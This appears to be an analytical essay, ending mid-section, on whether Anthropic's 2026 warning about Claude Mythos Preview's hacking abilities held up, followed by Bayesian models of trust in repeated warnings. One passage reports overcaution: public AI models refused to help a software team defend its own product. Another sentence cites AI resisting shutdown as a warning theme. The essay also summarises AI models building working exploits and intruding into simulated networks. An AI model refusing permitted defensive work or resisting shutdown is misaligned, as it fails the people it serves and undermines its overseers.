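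The credits cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because that figure values its own service at list price. They also worked as a free trial, since a company that has organised its security checks around Mythos may well go on to pay for it. The announcement also brought Anthropic enormous publicity eight weeks before it submitted its draft registration for a share offering.

Restricting Mythos mainly cost Anthropic the revenue from everyone it turned away, some of whom could go to a competitor. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available while Mythos stayed restricted, and according to O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch May 2026* (2026), some people called GPT-5.5 "Mythos-like hacking, open to all". Nobody has published an estimate of what Anthropic lost, so the restricted release is weak evidence of whether Anthropic was sincere.

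In May the company explained its reasons in more detail. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, so exploit building is the most important part of the warning to test.

### The first objections

Gary Marcus thought the announcement was overblown. One of his better points was that the Firefox experiment ran with some of the browser's protections switched off, so the 181 successes were not 181 ways into an ordinary user's computer. He was right, and many readers probably read too much into the number. But Opus 4.6 nearly always failed against the same weakened browser, so the experiment still showed a large improvement between the models.

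Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes two more objections. AISLE, a security startup, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, which would suggest that Mythos is less of a leap. However, recognising a flaw in a preselected passage of code is much easier than finding one in a large program that may not contain any. AISLE's result also gives no evidence about whether small models can build exploits. It does support the narrower criticism that defenders could have found many of these flaws earlier by running many copies of a weaker model.

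The other objection came from the maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in their code and raised four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos may have found so little because it was no better than those tools, or because they had left almost nothing to find. Either way, the result suggests that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws.

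### Tests by the British government

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, gives results from "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time.

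AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI called this a step up in a field where models were already improving quickly, a more modest description than "watershed".

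The model failed AISI's other simulation, which involved industrial equipment. Epoch AI notes that the version given to Glasswing partners later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, when no other model had completed it.

These simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no staff trying to stop the attack, and the tests did not penalise the model for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The finding is still worrying because many schools and small hospitals have weak defences.

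### Epoch AI's assessment

In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, collected the public evidence on whether Anthropic had exaggerated. It looked at finding flaws and building exploits separately, and reached a much clearer answer on exploits.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into a single index. The index estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Mythos Preview's score was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, which would not have reached that score until about November. The 90 percent interval was 3 to 13 months, so we can be fairly confident that there was a jump, but not of how large it was. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

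This helps to explain why some sceptics saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used tests that were too easy to show a difference, because both models scored close to the maximum.

The index also answers part of Marcus's objection, because Mythos Preview made large gains both on a benchmark with the standard protections on and on one with them off. A weakness of the index is that some of its scores come from AI companies testing their own models.

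Epoch AI had no flaw-finding benchmark that was still hard enough, so it counted the flaws that 21 notable organisations had published. The number rated high or critical was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. This is weaker evidence for Anthropic than it looks, because funding for finding flaws had also just increased. Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme called Daybreak. We can't tell how much of the rise came from better models rather than more spending without knowing what Opus 4.6 could have found with the same budget.

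Reports from Glasswing partners are mixed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers but had not found new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but it was counting OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thought Mythos Preview's main advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered, both of which save people time. It also concluded that the model's abilities weren't just "hype", and that wide access to them would probably force developers to fix flaws much faster.

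### Competitors restrict access too

Although Altman had accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, OpenAI, like Anthropic, now makes organisations register before they can use its models with the strongest hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Altman's complaint was about how Anthropic talked about the danger, so he hasn't strictly contradicted himself. But a company that thought the danger was imaginary would have little reason to make paying customers register, unless it was worried about lawsuits or the government. In June the Trump administration was debating how Anthropic should release its next models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

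Anthropic moved from a short list of partners to a registration system. In October it opened three levels of access for security professionals, including access to a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

Restrictions can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models refused to help a software team defend its own product. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a similar problem during a real attack and used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Attackers can download the same model, but they would not have registered for access anyway.

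### The same abilities in an open-weight model

Anthropic had predicted that other developers would soon match Mythos, and by June governments were worried about this too. Axios reported that security leaders from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI was only months away from sharply accelerating cyber threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute about restricting Mythos irrelevant. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025.

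In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. It had held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 29 September Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) announced that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

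Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an obvious interest in saying that its prediction had come true. Independent tests mostly support the claim, though they suggest GLM-5.3 was a little weaker than Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open model but behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, that would be shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

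The release gave critics a chance to test the warning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, had already criticized the reaction in April in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, though he granted that this case was more nuanced than earlier scares. In an essay in early autumn he went further, arguing that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold people feared and that more than a month later there was little public evidence of change. Even if Anthropic had accidentally released the files of Mythos itself in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more attacks, but thought this would be an acceleration rather than a new level of risk.

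Lambert was right to treat the warning as a prediction that could fail. But GLM-5.3 came out in August, after defenders had spent four months using Mythos and other models to look for flaws, so a quiet September can't show that April would have been quiet if a similar model had come out then. The evidence is even weaker if GLM-5.3 was slightly less capable than Mythos.

A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people in the industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote on 30 October that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability rather than collapse.

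Lambert looked up what people had said in April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos, while Anthropic had said only that the fallout "could be severe". Lambert argued that what matters is how people hear a warning, including people in government. This is a fair criticism of how Anthropic communicates, but it wouldn't be fair to mark its prediction as false because other people remember a stronger one.

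The same day, Epoch AI published an experiment that gave Lambert more reason to be nervous. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, this time with the browser's normal protections on. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but preparations brought the total to more than $100,000. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome and failed. Mozilla has since fixed one of the flaws used in the attacks on the latest versions. The experiment shows what an attacker could do cheaply, but it doesn't show that anyone has done it.

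### Flaws found, fixed and exploited

The number of known software flaws rose sharply in 2026. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks public records, counted 57,883 new ones in the first eight months. By 9 November the security firm VulnCheck had counted 93,450, and by 18 November the total had passed 100,000, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). If these counts are comparable, the monthly rate roughly doubled after August. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that VulnCheck attributes most of the year's increase to AI.

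According to Clubic, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. The total number of flaws has more than doubled since 2025, so a steady share means that the number exploited has also more than doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. People quote the steady share to show that AI has not helped attackers much, but Zero Day Clock warns against dividing exploited flaws by total flaws at all. More organisations can now register flaws, which raises the total without making attacks rarer, and catalogues date an exploited flaw from when they listed it rather than when the attacks began.

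Researchers also disagree about who has benefited. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher who thought AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. In September, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

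Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has found. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who has followed it since the spring, is unimpressed.

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In September, Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that developers had fixed few of the findings. By November, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 flaws had gone to maintainers without being marked as fixed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity calls the result "a staggering failure" and says the lack of evidence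 at the launch made him wonder whether it was a marketing campaign.

The ledger probably undercounts the repairs. Anthropic updates it rarely, and Garrity himself has traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to the company, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. The ledger also seems to leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products. But Garrity has good reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of the findings it has checked are real. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws matter, so it gains when people believe AI companies report too many unimportant ones.

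Garrity's most striking figure is that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws, which he takes as evidence against the danger. However, successful defence would produce the same result, because attackers get little use from a flaw that Anthropic found first and a developer then repaired. This is another example of the preparedness paradox, with better evidence than usual that somebody took the precaution. To measure the danger, we would have to look at flaws that attackers found with AI on their own, which aren't credited to Anthropic.

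### The alarm over SATAN

Security experts have worried before about giving everyone a powerful tool. In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked computers on a network for known weaknesses. Many people feared that amateurs would use it to break into computers everywhere, and Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over it. The widespread break-ins never happened, and administrators now routinely use similar scanners.

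The SATAN case supports Anthropic's view that defenders eventually gain from such tools. But it is a weak reason to relax about Mythos, because SATAN only reported weaknesses that experts already knew about, and administrators could often fix them immediately. Mythos finds flaws that have no fix yet, and it can also build the exploits. The commercial position was different too, since Farmer and Venema gave SATAN away and most of the alarm came from other people.

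### Capability, urgency and severity

Anthropic's claim about capability was largely true. AISI and Epoch AI both found a real advance, and the evidence is strongest for exploit building, which had worried Anthropic most. The claim that Mythos Preview was also far better than earlier models at finding flaws remains unproven, because nobody has given an older model the same budget. Readers who took the Firefox result as a measure of danger to ordinary users were misled.

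Anthropic was right that the abilities would spread before long. An open-weight model came close to matching them about four months later. Keeping Mythos off the market gave defenders a short head start, but judging by the ledger, they seem to have used much of it to find flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

The claim about severity is unresolved. Wiblin's stronger prediction looks wrong so far, since criminals have been able to download GLM-5.3 since August without causing a recognised disaster on that scale. But *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) compares the end of November with the first weeks of the Covid pandemic and lists recent incidents, including a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The list also includes a Microsoft outage and a halt to flights after a router upgrade, neither of which necessarily involved an attacker, and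 thieves were stealing large sums from cryptocurrency exchanges long before Mythos. Investigators would have to establish how often attackers used AI in breaches like these, and whether they could have succeeded without it, before anyone could call Anthropic's warning about severity correct or a false alarm.

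## How much a listener should discount a repeated warning

Most people who hear a new warning about AI can't check it, so they have to decide how much to believe a speaker who may have been wrong before. They can work this out with Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, once they have put rough numbers on how the speaker behaves.

### A small model of trust

Suppose the speaker is either honest or a promoter. An honest speaker warns 90 percent of the time when a danger is real and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. A promoter always warns. The listener is 80 percent sure the speaker is honest and thinks there is a 5 percent chance the danger is real.

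If the danger is real, the chance of hearing a warning is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 1), or 0.92. If it isn't, the chance is (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 1), or 0.28. Dividing the two gives the likelihood ratio, about 3.3, which means that a warning is 3.3 times as likely when the danger is real. Bayes' rule then gives the new estimate:

(0.05 × 0.92) ÷ (0.05 × 0.92 + 0.95 × 0.28) = 0.147

The warning raises the listener's estimate of the danger from 5 percent to 14.7 percent. If it proves to be a false alarm, trust in the speaker falls to (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ 0.28, or 29 percent, because a promoter would certainly have given the warning, while an honest speaker would have done so only one time in ten. The same steps give the rest of the table.

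| | Trust in the speaker | Estimate of the danger after a new warning |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 14.7% |
| After one false alarm | 29% | 6.4% |
| After two false alarms | 4% | 5.2% |

By the third warning, the listener learns almost nothing. Trust falls this fast because honest speakers rarely give false alarms. If they gave them 30 percent of the time, one false alarm would leave trust at 55 percent rather than 29. Listeners should therefore be more forgiving of false alarms when they know a subject is hard to forecast.

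Someone who sincerely believes that every new AI system could be fatal will warn every time, just as a dishonest promoter would, so a listener should discount both speakers' warnings by the same amount. To set that discount, the listener needs to know whether the speaker would have kept quiet if there had been no danger.

A warning also lowers trust before anyone knows whether it was right. With these numbers, an honest speaker warns only 14 percent of the time overall, so hearing a warning cuts the listener's trust from 80 percent to 36. If the speaker then warns of an unrelated danger while the first warning is unresolved, the listener's estimate of the new danger rises only from 5 percent to 7. Many AI warnings are unresolved, and a listener can reasonably grow sceptical of someone who keeps issuing them even if none has proved false.

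Even a correct warning lowers trust slightly, from 80 percent to 78, because a promoter never misses a real danger and an honest speaker sometimes does. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, found a similar effect in a model of an adviser who might be biased towards one answer. Giving that answer lowers the adviser's reputation even when it turns out to be right. An honest adviser who wants people to listen next time therefore has a reason to avoid that answer, and if the reason is strong enough, the advice conveys nothing. A researcher with worrying test results might likewise keep quiet to avoid sounding like the people who always predict doom. People do seem to feel this pressure. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, found them reluctant to warn of unlikely disasters for fear of blame.

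### Promoters who think ahead

In the small model, promoters always warn, so a single silence would completely convince the listener that the speaker is not a promoter. A clever promoter would therefore sometimes stay silent, and could then exploit the listener's trust.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) examines how one person decides whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and who can be judged only by what they do. The other person can benefit from building a reputation for reliability and, in some situations, from later exploiting it. Morris explains that in games of this kind, an adviser whose interests oppose the listener's will sometimes tell the truth, in order to be believed later, and sometimes lie.

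*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives the example of a board, perhaps of a trade union club, that has to fill a post. A dull but safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board. A more able one is worth 1 if he follows its preferred policy and 0 if he doesn't, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its aims. For a single term, the board would choose the safe candidate.

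Over five terms, the board can do better by appointing the able candidate for the first four. If he secretly opposes the board, he behaves perfectly for three terms to keep the job, has an even chance of misbehaving in the fourth, and does as he likes in the fifth. His three good terms leave the board's estimate of the chance that he is a friend at one in three, because a friend and an enemy would both have behaved well. Good behaviour in the fourth term raises it to one in two, because an enemy might have misbehaved by then.

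A few accurate warnings are weaker evidence of an AI company's good faith than actions that harm its own interests. Anthropic's claim about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview was largely true, but a company that planned to mislead people later would also want its early claims to be accurate. This doesn't show that Anthropic has such a plan.

The company might also use the reputation it gained by being right about one danger to reassure regulators that a profitable new system was safe. If that reassurance were false, believing it would usually be worse than believing a false alarm, because the result could be a disaster rather than wasted precautions.

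### Warnings of small chances

In the small model, a warning is a claim that the danger is there, so the model doesn't fit a speaker who thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance of danger.

Suppose someone gives ten independent warnings, each of a 10 percent risk, and nothing happens. The chance of this was 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, if the figures were right, and 100 percent if the dangers were imaginary. A listener who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now give the speaker's figures a 26 percent chance of being right. By contrast, ten false alarms in the small model would have cut trust to less than one in a billion.

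In Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers run out after the boy's warning, find no wolf and call him an alarmist. By his third warning nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all. Woods compares this with the flu and SARS scares that proved less serious than people had feared and left them less inclined to worry before Covid-19.

A run of warnings that don't come true is still some evidence that the speaker overstates the risk. If a speaker gives 29 independent warnings of a 10 percent risk, the chance that none comes true is below 5 percent. With ten warnings of a 50 percent risk, it is about one in a thousand. Speakers who never give a number can't easily defend their record by saying the risk was low, because nobody can work out how many of their warnings should have come true.

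The warnings may also depend on one another. If ten warnings all rest on the same idea, such as that AI systems will resist being shut down, they may well all come true or all fail to. If they are completely dependent in this way, the chance that none comes true is 90 percent rather than 35 percent, so the record is even weaker evidence against the speaker.

### When a doubtful warning deserves action

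A listener can doubt a warning and still be wise to act on it. Weather forecasters use a simple rule for such decisions. If precautions cost *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, they are worth taking when the probability of the event is greater than *C*/*L*.

Suppose a town can protect itself from a $100 million flood by spending $1 million each time it hears a warning. Its threshold for acting is a 1 percent chance of a flood. If one warning in fifty is right, the chance is 2 percent, so the town should act. Over fifty warnings it spends $50 million and avoids a loss of $100 million, even though 49 of them were not followed by a flood. If the defences prevent only half the damage, the threshold doubles to 2 percent and the town breaks even.

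Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same rule to explain why people panic when nothing is wrong. Someone hears a noise that could be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and being caught means losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 percent. Nesse concludes that 99 percent of such flights will be false alarms. That figure applies only to noises right at the threshold. Some noises will be more lion-like, so the overall share should be lower, but the general point still holds. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse admits to not believing the calculation at first.

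Nesse's principle applies when responding takes little effort and failing to respond does great harm. It also suggests that better information can reduce false alarms without making people less safe. Someone who learns to distinguish the sound of a lion from the sound of wind can run less often, and better tests of AI systems would reduce false alarms in the same way.

Under the rule and the small model, whether the villagers would be right to stay at home depends on their threshold. A listener whose threshold is 10 percent should act on the first warning, when the probability of danger is 14.7 percent, but if that proves a false alarm, should ignore the second, when the probability is 6.4 percent. A listener whose threshold is 1 percent should act every time, however little trust remains, because the danger was 5 percent likely before any warning.

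People who warn about AI propose measures that would impose very different burdens. Making companies report serious incidents is a small burden compared with the possible harm, so even a rather unreliable warning could justify it. A long halt to development would sacrifice much more, including whatever good the delayed systems would have done, so justifying it requires a higher probability of harm or a larger possible loss.

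The rule becomes hard to use if the loss is human extinction, because *C*/*L* is then close to zero for almost any precaution. People who followed it mechanically would act on every crank's prediction of doomsday. Anders Sandberg, who writes about catastrophic risks on the blog that carries *Don’t Worry*, considers ignoring any risk of destroying the world below one in 10 billion, at which fewer than one person would die on average. But he doubts that any sharp line works, and thinks the probability of a strange danger is often hard to estimate. A listener therefore needs some reason besides the size of the disaster to take the probability seriously, such as a known mechanism or a worrying test result.

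### Forecasting for impatient villagers

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to the fable. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they respond, and that a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each. Responding costs $60 and the possible loss is $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10 percent likely. Up to nine in ten of his cries could then be false alarms. In the story the villagers stop responding after two or three, and Roulston and Smith wonder whether we judge the boy too harshly.

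If listeners are this impatient, the forecaster may do better by warning less often. Roulston and Smith assume that the share of listeners who respond equals the forecaster's threshold, so a forecaster who warns whenever the probability reaches 10 percent gets a response from only 10 percent of them. They also assume that the forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. If precautions cost almost nothing and the threshold is *t*, warnings prevent a share *t*(1 − *t*²) of the losses. A threshold of 10 percent prevents about 10 percent of the losses. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58 percent, which prevents 38 percent of them.

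This is close to the 60 percent threshold that Britain's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. But forecast probabilities for rare events usually aren't spread evenly. If forecasters are hardly ever confident and listeners strongly dislike false alarms, choosing the best threshold saves less than 5 percent of the cost, because few forecasts reach it. Roulston and Smith also say that nobody understands well how false alarms affect people's willingness to respond.

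*Optimal Credible Warnings*, by Akakpo, Boucher and Boucher, comes to a different conclusion. It models an authority that issues flood warnings to people who revise their trust after both false alerts and missed floods. In the model, an authority with low credibility warns at a lower probability of flooding than a trusted one does. The best policy for a distrusted speaker therefore depends on which errors make listeners lose trust, and a speaker who waits for near certainty risks staying silent before a disaster.

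A 58 percent threshold would be absurd for AI. Even Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is far below it, so a company that followed the rule would never mention the danger. Roulston and Smith recommend giving the probability and letting listeners decide what to do, since listeners differ in what they stand to lose. That works only if people keep the number in mind. According to a comment beneath Woods's parable, a boy who reports a 5 percent chance each evening is giving information, but if he shouts "wolf" whenever the chance reaches 5 percent, he will soon sound like an oversensitive car alarm.

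### The advantage of always saying no

Sceptics also need a track record, but they can get a very good one without knowing anything. Scott Alexander's essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", which Mowshowitz quotes and answers in *Rock is Strong*, describes a security guard who hears noises at a pillow shop. The noise has always been the wind, so he stops checking. Alexander writes that a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it could do the guard's job, since both would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

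In another of Alexander's stories, a queen rules an island whose volcano has a one-in-a-thousand chance of erupting each year. Honest experts sometimes tell her the lava looks strange. Others always say the volcano isn't erupting, and she promotes them because they are always right. After five hundred years she has no honest experts left, and the volcano erupts and kills everyone. The chance of five centuries without an eruption was 61 percent, so a perfect record was weak evidence that the advisers knew anything about volcanoes.

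Alexander thinks such experts also create false confidence. Someone who thinks a disaster is 99.9 percent unlikely may become even more certain after several experts agree, without noticing that they all relied on the same rule of thumb. A commentator who has dismissed every frightening story about AI could have an excellent record for the same reason, as could a rock with the same verdict written on it. A speaker who warns about every new system is no more informative, because the warning is the same whatever the system can do.

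Mowshowitz replies that ignoring warnings is sometimes the right policy. In Alexander's story about a port, a weatherman who never predicts hurricanes becomes famous. Mowshowitz argues that the town may be better off without the other forecasters' warnings if only 2 percent of them come true and each one stops all shipping. This is the cost-loss rule again, and he accepts that the answer would be very different if the hurricane could kill everyone.

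His advice to the queen is more useful than either rock. She should have other people judge whether each warning was reasonable given what the experts knew, reward the reasonable ones, and become suspicious if too many years pass without a warning. A government could treat AI companies the same way by examining the test results behind a warning, whether or not a disaster followed. It would need access to those results, which companies often keep private.

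### One reputation for many speakers

The small model has one speaker, but listeners often judge everyone who warns about AI together. If a listener treats them all as a single source, one company's false alarm lowers trust in everyone from 80 percent to 29 percent. If the listener judges them separately, trust in the others stays at 80 percent. Neither approach is quite right, because people who warn about AI are separate sources but often read the same papers and move between the same employers.

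To be consistent, a listener should use the same approach when speakers agree. If two speakers are independent, hearing both of them warn raises a 5 percent estimate to 36 percent. If the second is only repeating the first, the estimate stays at 14.7 percent, where the first warning left it. It is inconsistent for safety advocates to count a thousand signatures as a thousand pieces of evidence but say that one signatory's mistakes don't reflect on the others, or for critics to dismiss a group's warnings as repetition but count each of its failed predictions as a separate failure.

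A shared reputation also encourages exaggeration. Someone who makes a dramatic claim gets the attention, but if the claim proves false, everyone who warns about AI is trusted less. Careful researchers can do little about this except criticise exaggerated claims before events disprove them.

### What a quiet record says about the danger

When a listener in the small model loses all trust in a speaker, their estimate of the danger goes back to 5 percent, not to zero. The villagers had good reason to stop believing the boy, but his lies were not evidence of how many wolves lived in the hills. Someone who finds Altman or Amodei untrustworthy still has to work out how dangerous AI is from other evidence.

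But the absence of wolves is also evidence. The small model keeps the starting estimate fixed at 5 percent, while a real villager who had seen no wolf for ten years would lower it, and would lower it just as much if the boy had never shouted. Benoît and Dubra (2007) point out in *The Problem of Prevention* that when people understand a risk poorly, good experiences can lead even rational people to underestimate it and spend too little on prevention.

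Extinction warnings are an extreme case, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Anyone who checks the record will find only warnings that haven't come true, whether the risk was one in a million or one in three. Correct predictions of smaller events, such as software flaws, add some credibility, but they don't make anyone an authority on human extinction.

Past safety is also weaker evidence of future safety if the technology keeps changing. Suppose the first generation of an AI system has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the chance triples with each generation. The first four generations would then have a 96 percent chance of causing none, but the fifth would have an 8.1 percent chance of causing one. These numbers are invented, and better safeguards could make the risk fall instead. But a listener could not tell from four generations without a disaster whether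 the risk was rising or falling.

Sandberg's *Don't Worry* gives the example of a 1940 *Scientific American* article, "Don't Worry—it Can't Happen", about fears that experiments with uranium might set off an explosion. French physicists had found that their chain reaction died out. They cautioned that this might be true only under the conditions of their experiment, but according to the article most scientists thought it was probably true in general. Engineers then changed the conditions, making a reactor by slowing the neutrons down and a bomb by using different material.

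Sandberg thinks people make the same mistake when they argue that AI is too unreliable to be dangerous. Evidence from today's systems supports a claim about later ones only if it concerns what makes AI dangerous, and if either the conditions can't change or the results extend smoothly to new conditions. An AI system that will always make mistakes could still do great harm, as people who make mistakes often do.

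## What research on false alarms has found

When Roulston and Smith worked out how often the boy in the fable should shout, they had to guess how quickly villagers lose patience. Other researchers have measured this in laboratories, after real storms and, in one case, in wild magpies.

### Eight magpies and a rubber snake

Western Australian magpies live in groups and warn each other of predators. For *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm calls* (2019), Silvestri, Morgan and Ridley recorded two members of each of eight groups and played their alarm calls to a third member. They paired one caller's alarms with a rubber snake, which they pulled through the grass on fishing line, and played the other caller's alarms without the snake. The birds heard each call eight times, about 30 seconds apart.

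With no snake present, the animals spent 59 percent of their time on the lookout after the first call and 9 percent after the eighth. With a snake present, the figure fell from 72 percent to 56 percent. This is habituation, in which an animal responds less as a signal is repeated.

Both callers gave the same number of alarms, so alarm fatigue alone can't explain the difference. But the snake itself could, since a magpie that can see one will stay alert whatever it hears. A better test came ten minutes later, when the researchers played one call from each bird with no snake in either case. The magpies responded more strongly to the caller whose alarms had been true. They had learned to distrust one group member without learning to ignore alarms in general, which is a clear example of the cry-wolf effect. The percentages are rough because the study had only eight birds, and the researchers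 didn't check whether the distrust lasted until the next day.

### Salting roads on a computer's advice

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) looked for the same effect in 354 psychology students. Each student played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Under the cost-loss rule, salting pays whenever the chance of freezing is at least 20 percent.

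Most students also got advice from a computer. It recommended salt to some students whenever the chance of freezing reached 10 percent, and to others only when it reached 20, 30 or 40 percent. All students had the same weather, with 18 freezing nights. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the full results.

| Computer advised salt from | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
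|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares students who got the advice with students who got none. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference to what they did.

In LeClerc and Joslyn's study of weather warnings, 38 false alarms rather than 29 lowered both trust and compliance, and raised the average expected cost of a night from $1,019 to $1,056. They called the effect moderate and described false alarms as "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

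The cry-wolf effect may be even smaller than that result suggests. Advice to salt the roads on 56 nights out of 60 gives hardly any information, and following it costs more than following the 20 percent version. Students may have ignored it because the false alarms annoyed them, or just because they noticed that the advice was poor, and the experiment can't show which.

The experiment gave little support to Roulston and Smith's suggestion that forecasters might get more people to respond by warning less often. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent left compliance almost unchanged (1.11 against 1.10) and had no significant effect on trust or the quality of decisions. At 40 percent, students said they trusted the forecasts as much as other students did, but they ignored the advice. LeClerc suspects that freezing nights that came without a warning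 had discouraged them from following it.

Giving students the probability of freezing worked better. Half of those who received advice also saw this probability for each night. At the 20 percent threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost from $1,050 to $991, compared with a best possible cost of $920. Trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83, but that difference could be due to chance.

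Probabilities can also make people too relaxed. In an earlier version of the game, LeClerc looked at nights when the chance of freezing was between about 17 and 23 percent, just high enough to make salting worthwhile. Students who saw the probability salted less often on those nights than students who saw only a predicted temperature. One in five sounds low, even when the penalty is large enough to justify acting. In the same game, students who began with a run of inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

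### Advice, probabilities, or both

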